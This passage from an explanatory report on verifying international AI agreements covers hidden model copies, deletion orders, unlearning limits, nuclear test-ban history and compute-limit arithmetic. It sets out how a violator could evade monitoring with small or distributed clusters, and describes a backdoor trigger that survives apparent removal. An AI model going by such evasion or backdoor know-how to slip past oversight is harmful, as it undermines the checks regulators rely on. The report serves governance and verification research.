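Inspectors might detect a large secret training run, but the use of a missing copy would be harder to detect because running a model takes far less hardware. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters just fits into the memory of one H100, and DeepSeek-V3's weights fit into that of 16, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the MIRI draft.

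Random inspections are of little use against a single cluster of this size. For a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the places where it could be.

The other methods for detecting training don't help much either. A power meter can detect the rhythm of training, but chips that only answer requests don't produce that rhythm. A training run also has to continue for weeks or months, whereas the owner of a hidden copy can leave it on a drive for years and run it only when needed.

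The number of chips limits what the owner can do with a remaining copy of the weights. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second, the rate in Cankaya and colleagues' example, 16 chips would produce about 2.8 billion tokens a day. That is far too little to serve a country but could be plenty for a small team using the model for research or cyberattacks. Barnett is especially worried about models that can do AI research, because they could speed up progress without any large training run.

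If a developer has trained a dangerous model, Barnett recommends at least monitoring what the developer's chips run and continuing to watch for theft. Fully containing the model would require monitoring even small clusters. Barnett considers this so hard that not training the model would be far cheaper.

### What regulators accept as deletion

Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models, and have accepted much weaker evidence of deletion than a rival state would want. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), one FTC settlement required the deletion of any algorithms derived wholly or partly from data that a company had illegally collected from Facebook users.

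In January 2021 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its training data, so deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what it had gained from them. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models. In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed in its own compliance report that it had done so.

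The company therefore certified its own deletion, and Mintz mentions no technical search for copies. Self-certification may be adequate for an ordinary business. A company that lies to a regulator risks penalties, its employees can report it, and it would have trouble selling a product based on a model it claims to have destroyed. These pressures would be much weaker for a government that secretly kept a model for military use.

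The FTC may also be losing interest in the remedy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

Copyright law could provide another reason to delete models. *Position* (2026) argues that weights are stable files from which people can recover protected works, so the weights can count as infringing copies. On this view, a filter that blocks the model from reproducing a book doesn't cure the infringement, because the book is still in the file. If courts agreed, they would have a reason to order the weights destroyed, but no better way than the FTC to check whether copies of the weights remained.

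European data protection addresses the problem earlier. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which examines the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on anonymisation, treats the release of weights as irreversible, even if the developer shares them only with a known partner. Any assessment of whether the weights expose personal data therefore depends on evidence gathered before the release. An arms control agreement would also benefit from having checks in place before anyone can copy the weights.

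### Why unlearning is a different claim

Research on machine unlearning also refers to deletion, but there it means removing the influence of particular data from a model. If a patient withdraws consent, for example, a hospital may want a version of its model that no longer depends on that patient's records. The claim of deletion applies only to the new version, and the old one may still exist on a backup drive.

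Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, distinguish exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data, and the simplest method is to retrain from scratch. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model to get close to that result with less computation. Xue and colleagues warn that a model can pass one test of forgetting and fail another, which lets a provider present only the favourable result.

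Tests that look only at a model's answers cannot prove that it has lost information. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They showed that, for any model that appears to have forgotten something, everything the original model had learned can be added to its hidden layers and connected to the output by weights of zero. The modified model gives the same answer to every possible question, but someone with access to its internal layers could recover the information.

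Their experiment shows that this can happen in practice. They trained image-recognition networks on data that included poisoned pictures, which taught the networks to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared. They then edited one layer to remove the trigger's effect, using only 10% of the poisoned pictures. The trigger's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%, so the removal appeared successful. But earlier layers still stored the trigger, and it worked again after one to ten further training steps.

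Cryptography can prove that someone carried out an agreed unlearning procedure. In *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025), a company asks the owners of phones or other devices to remove certain data from their personal versions of its model. Each device sets selected weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve accuracy. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the procedure, which lets the company check this without seeing the personal weights. For an image-recognition model, the proof took about two hours.

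The proof explicitly excludes the old model, and an archival copy may remain on the device. Maheri and colleagues promise only "verifiable use", meaning that the device must base its later answers and updates on the new version. A treaty could apply the same idea to monitored chips by requiring proof that they run only approved models. That would keep a deleted model off those chips, but it would not prevent a copy from running elsewhere.

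Some unlearning systems depend on keeping old versions of the model. In *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) consider models that many organisations train together. They want participants to be able to withdraw a deletion request, which requires saved checkpoints to restore the forgotten knowledge. Keeping these checkpoints is sensible for a hospital network, but an agreement to destroy a model would have to prohibit them.

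### Proving that someone kept a file

The opposite claim, that a developer still has a model, is much easier to prove. The developer divides the weights file into blocks and publishes a fingerprint calculated from all of them. From time to time, a verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, and the developer returns them with the data needed to check them against the fingerprint. If 1% of the blocks were missing, checking 300 random blocks would expose the loss about 95% of the time. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can answer without revealing the blocks.

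Earlier copying doesn't weaken a proof that the weights still exist, because one surviving copy is enough. Storing a model of several terabytes is also cheap, at perhaps a few hundred dollars a year. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and outsiders could use such proofs to check such a promise. An auditor would first have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model, since a developer could otherwise register a file of zeros and preserve that instead.

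Two states that couldn't agree to destroy a model could use the same method to keep an encrypted copy in a jointly guarded vault. Regular proofs would show that the registered file was still complete, and cameras and seals would show that nobody had opened the vault. But these checks would all still pass if someone had copied the weights before they went in.

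## How much remaining doubt an agreement can accept

No combination of checks on chips, training runs and deletions reduces the probability of a violation to zero. A verifier can estimate the remaining probability with Bayes' rule, but governments still have to decide how much they will accept. In the early 1960s, a dispute over how much doubt to accept helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests.

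### Three inspections or seven

Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three.

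Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from seismology, and that each expressed a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about the number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. There were other obstacles as well. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* lists disputes over how the inspectors would work and over the number, location and quality of seismic stations.

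In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested accepting three inspections for the whole Soviet Union and adding two that inspectors could use only in the Kurile Islands. On average, 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuriles, which had no important military installations. Wiesner expected this arrangement to deter secret nuclear tests about as well as five inspections anywhere in the country.

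Arithmetic supports him. Suppose there are 100 suspicious tremors a year, 38 of them in the Kuriles, and one of the 100 is a nuclear test. Five random inspections have a 5% chance of reaching the right site. With two inspections in the Kuriles and three elsewhere, the chance is 5.3% if the test took place in the Kuriles and 4.8% if it did not. With this split, the Soviet Union would have admitted no more inspectors to the rest of its territory than it had already offered.

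On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The American and British negotiators then offered a ban without inspections that covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. Leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks, made the remaining doubt tolerable. An AI agreement can also exclude activities that would require intrusive checks, as the MIRI draft does by leaving training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted.

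### When cheating pays

One way to judge whether verification is good enough is to ask whether it would deter a violator. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed. If others catch it, which happens with probability P, it loses that gain and pays a penalty L. On average, cheating is then worth

(1 − P)G − PL

This is positive, and cheating therefore pays, only if

P < G / (G + L)

If the gain is as large as the penalty, a 50% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. If the gain is three times the penalty, the chance must be at least 75%, and if the gain is ten times the penalty, at least 91%.

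The condition assumes that the government weighs its options rationally and knows the figures. In practice, a government acts on its own estimate of P, so a leader who wrongly believes that the chance of detection is 50% may cheat when it is really 80%. Verifiers therefore have a reason to demonstrate some of what they can detect. The size of G is even less certain. If a lead in AI would be permanent and decisive, as Daley considers possible, any realistic penalty would be far smaller than G. The condition also assumes that a government loses nothing by complying, but one that expects its rival to cheat will compare the risk of cheating with the risk of falling behind.

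Punishment doesn't always follow detection either. If other states act on only 80% of the violations they detect, the required chance of detection rises from 75% to 94%. If they act on only 70%, even detecting every violation is not enough. Barnett thinks stopping a violator might in extreme cases require military force, which leaders may be unwilling to promise, but expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would also be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. Syria is a discouraging precedent, since no state ever requested a challenge inspection there.

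The assumption that a violator loses its gain is especially doubtful for AI. If inspectors discover a training run after someone has copied the weights, the violator suffers the penalty but keeps the model. Daley writes that a system which detects a run this late "provides information, not a warning". When the violator keeps its gain, cheating is worthwhile whenever P < G/L, so if the gain is three times the penalty, even certain detection would not make cheating a losing choice.

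### A significant quantity for AI

Nuclear inspectors have fixed standards for how large a violation they must detect and how soon. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium such as Iran's. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

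The timeliness goal depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors have to look for both a single large theft and a series of small ones that add up to a significant quantity.

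For AI, the obvious counterpart to a quantity of nuclear material is a number of FLOP, but existing proposals for a strict limit range from 10^24 to 10^27. A FLOP limit also has to fall as algorithms improve, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1963. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Ansari notes that the Act allows updates to that figure but has no automatic formula for them.

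The parties could instead define a significant violation by how long a lead it would give the violator. Suppose permitted training stops at 10^24 FLOP and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would then produce a model that permitted training could match about two years later. If the parties judged that a six-month lead would not be decisive, they could tolerate undetected runs up to about 1.7 times the limit. However, nobody knows how long a lead would have to be to become decisive, and AI that speeds up research could make even a short one dangerous.

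Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that also cap computing speed. A cluster at the lower cap of 10^19 FLOP per second would need 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the higher cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would need 116 days. Such a cap guarantees other states a minimum time to react if the cluster obeys it.

Parshall gives inspectors two years to find a covert run. The period comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

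T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

If a training run lasts too long, a later run with better hardware, better methods or more money will overtake it. The longest run worth doing therefore depends on how fast computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending grow each year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates this limit as about 4.5 months at today's growth rates and 740 days under an agreement that slows all three.

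A sensible violator would therefore take at most two years, and one with many chips would finish much sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal up to 100,000 H100s at one site. Running at 40% of their peak rate, those chips would need about 10 months to reach 10^27 FLOP but only seven hours to reach 10^24. The strictest limit, 10^24 FLOP, leaves almost no time to react to a large hidden site, and because finished weights can be copied in minutes, there is no conversion time after training.

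### Rebuilding a deleted model

A developer that deletes a model still has the training data, the code, the chips and the staff, who know which methods worked. It can train the model again, and with better methods it will need less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a model that originally took C FLOP takes this much after t years:

C(t) = C / g^t

Estimates of g range from about 1.6 to 60. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at about 1.6 when data and model size stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives roughly 3.5 from the length of the tasks models can complete, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually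 be 60× per Year* gets its estimate of 60 by tracking the least computation any model has needed to reach a given level.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a deleted model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The last column gives the time until a run within the MIRI draft's limit could reproduce the model.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
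|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

The 1.6-fold estimate is probably too low for this purpose because it excludes better training data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of progress and which a rebuilding team could use. MIRI's estimate measures the right thing, since a rebuilding team is catching up with a known level of ability, but it combines separate trends using subjective weights. Epoch AI warns that such trends are often based on only a handful of models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude and calls for better measurements.

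An agreement might also slow the decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may come from the growth of training runs, because some improvements save more computation at larger scales. Capping the size of runs would then stop part of the gain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes 1.5-fold yearly gains under a regime that restricts research, down from threefold today. That seems plausible if the restrictions work, but nobody has tried them.

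Saved output from the deleted model could greatly reduce the computation needed to rebuild it. In distillation, developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% of the computation. An agreement to delete a model would therefore have to cover large stores of its answers as well.

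How long deleting a model delays its re-creation depends mainly on who controls the chips. An owner of 100,000 unrestricted H100s could repeat a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. If no copy survived and inspectors limited training runs to 10^24 FLOP, the delay would be about four years if training efficiency tripled each year, or eleven if it grew 1.5-fold each year. Verifying deletion is hardly worthwhile unless training is also limited.

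### Ambiguous findings

An alarm may come from a violation, a faulty meter or a mistyped serial number. If governments treated every alarm as proof of a violation, false alarms would soon destroy the agreement, but if they accepted every excuse, a violator would have little to fear.

A second, independent check resolves many of these cases. Suppose the probability of a violation is 10% before any check, and each check has a 95% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate. One alarm raises the probability of a violation to 68%. A second alarm raises it to 98%, and a second check without an alarm returns it to 10%. Acting only when both checks raise an alarm cuts the false alarm rate from one in 20 to one in 400, while the detection probability falls just from 95% to 90%.

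Baker and colleagues propose a response that becomes more intrusive while doubt persists. The verifier first asks for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides. It can then conduct more interviews and take larger samples at the suspicious organisation or site. If it suspects an undeclared site, a challenge inspection would fit at this stage. If doubt remains, the prover can let automated tests reveal more than whether it complied, or let more people examine its declarations. As a last step, the verifier's own staff might read the prover's code.

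Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties when the evidence remains inconclusive. Otherwise a state could build up a large violation from many small ones, each too ambiguous to punish. They add that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so other governments would not have to prove what the state was hiding.

This sequence may take too long under a strict limit. A suspect cluster of 290 H100s needs 100 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which leaves time for questions and a visit. A cluster of 10,000 needs three days, so the verifier would have to demand that the owner switch it off before answering questions. Baker and colleagues reserve such pauses for extreme cases because of their cost. At $2 per chip-hour, a price they use in another calculation, pausing 10,000 H100s for a week would cost about $3.4 million. The parties could set up a fund to compensate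 owners who turned out to be innocent, although pausing a million chips for a week would cost about $340 million.

### What honest parties give up

Every step of this response requires an honest state to reveal more. Daley points out that inspectors who check a large cluster may learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Data that seem harmless today may reveal more in a few years, when a rival can analyse them with better AI.

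Daley describes how such fears can reinforce themselves. A government that worries about spying provides less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which increase the first government's fear of spying. During the test-ban talks, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

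To limit what inspectors learn, Baker and colleagues prefer automated tests that reveal only whether a state complied. Daley wants the parties to measure in advance what each method leaks, and to let the inspected state see what inspectors collected and kept. But Daley describes the idea that this could work with a rival state as conjecture.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible. Like Wiesner's proposal for the Kuriles, this would let inspectors do most of their work where a state has least to hide. It would not help with chips that the armed forces already keep in secret facilities. Barnett thinks states may refuse to open such facilities even if they contain nothing forbidden, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the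 START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust.

Sovereignty is also at stake because some devices that monitor chips could disable them too. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. The owner's government could block enforcement against itself if it had a veto, but otherwise it would have to accept that foreign governments could shut down its data centres. A state that expects to win the AI race has little reason to accept these burdens or the scrutiny, so Daley considers an agreement more likely while neither side is confident of a lasting lead.

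### Whether verification can be ready in time

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verifying compliance for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They think each of their six verification layers could be enough on its own if fully developed, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. Harack and colleagues think that compliance with rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their scheme requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

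Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armed forces use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover. This makes their conclusion more robust, but it remains a judgement about systems that nobody has yet built at scale. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years.

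Ansari is less confident about the schedule, because the mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. The scheme of Harack and colleagues could be ready sooner if engineers can add the monitoring hardware to existing data centres. Ansari also argues for requiring that tampering leave evidence inspectors can find, as with IAEA seals, which is more attainable than making tampering impossible.

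Barnett's main objection is that even with perfect monitoring of large clusters, limits on training computation would become infeasible if a dangerous model needed only a single consumer graphics chip. Distributed training also makes large runs harder to notice. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that new methods often cut communication between chips by a factor of up to 500. In one run over the internet, sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. But these methods do not reduce the total computation, so Kryś and colleagues expect control over large numbers of chips to remain important.

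The two sides disagree more about how fast the compute needed for a dangerous model will fall before verification is ready than about the seals and meters themselves. Suppose such a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and verification is ready in five years. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, training will then take 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 3,900 H100s running for 100 days. Baker and colleagues think their verification layers could cover a project of that size. If efficiency triples each year, 120 H100s would be enough, and a violator could hide them in an ordinary building. Barnett therefore thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months needs some restrictions on research, even though these are harder to verify than a limit on chips.
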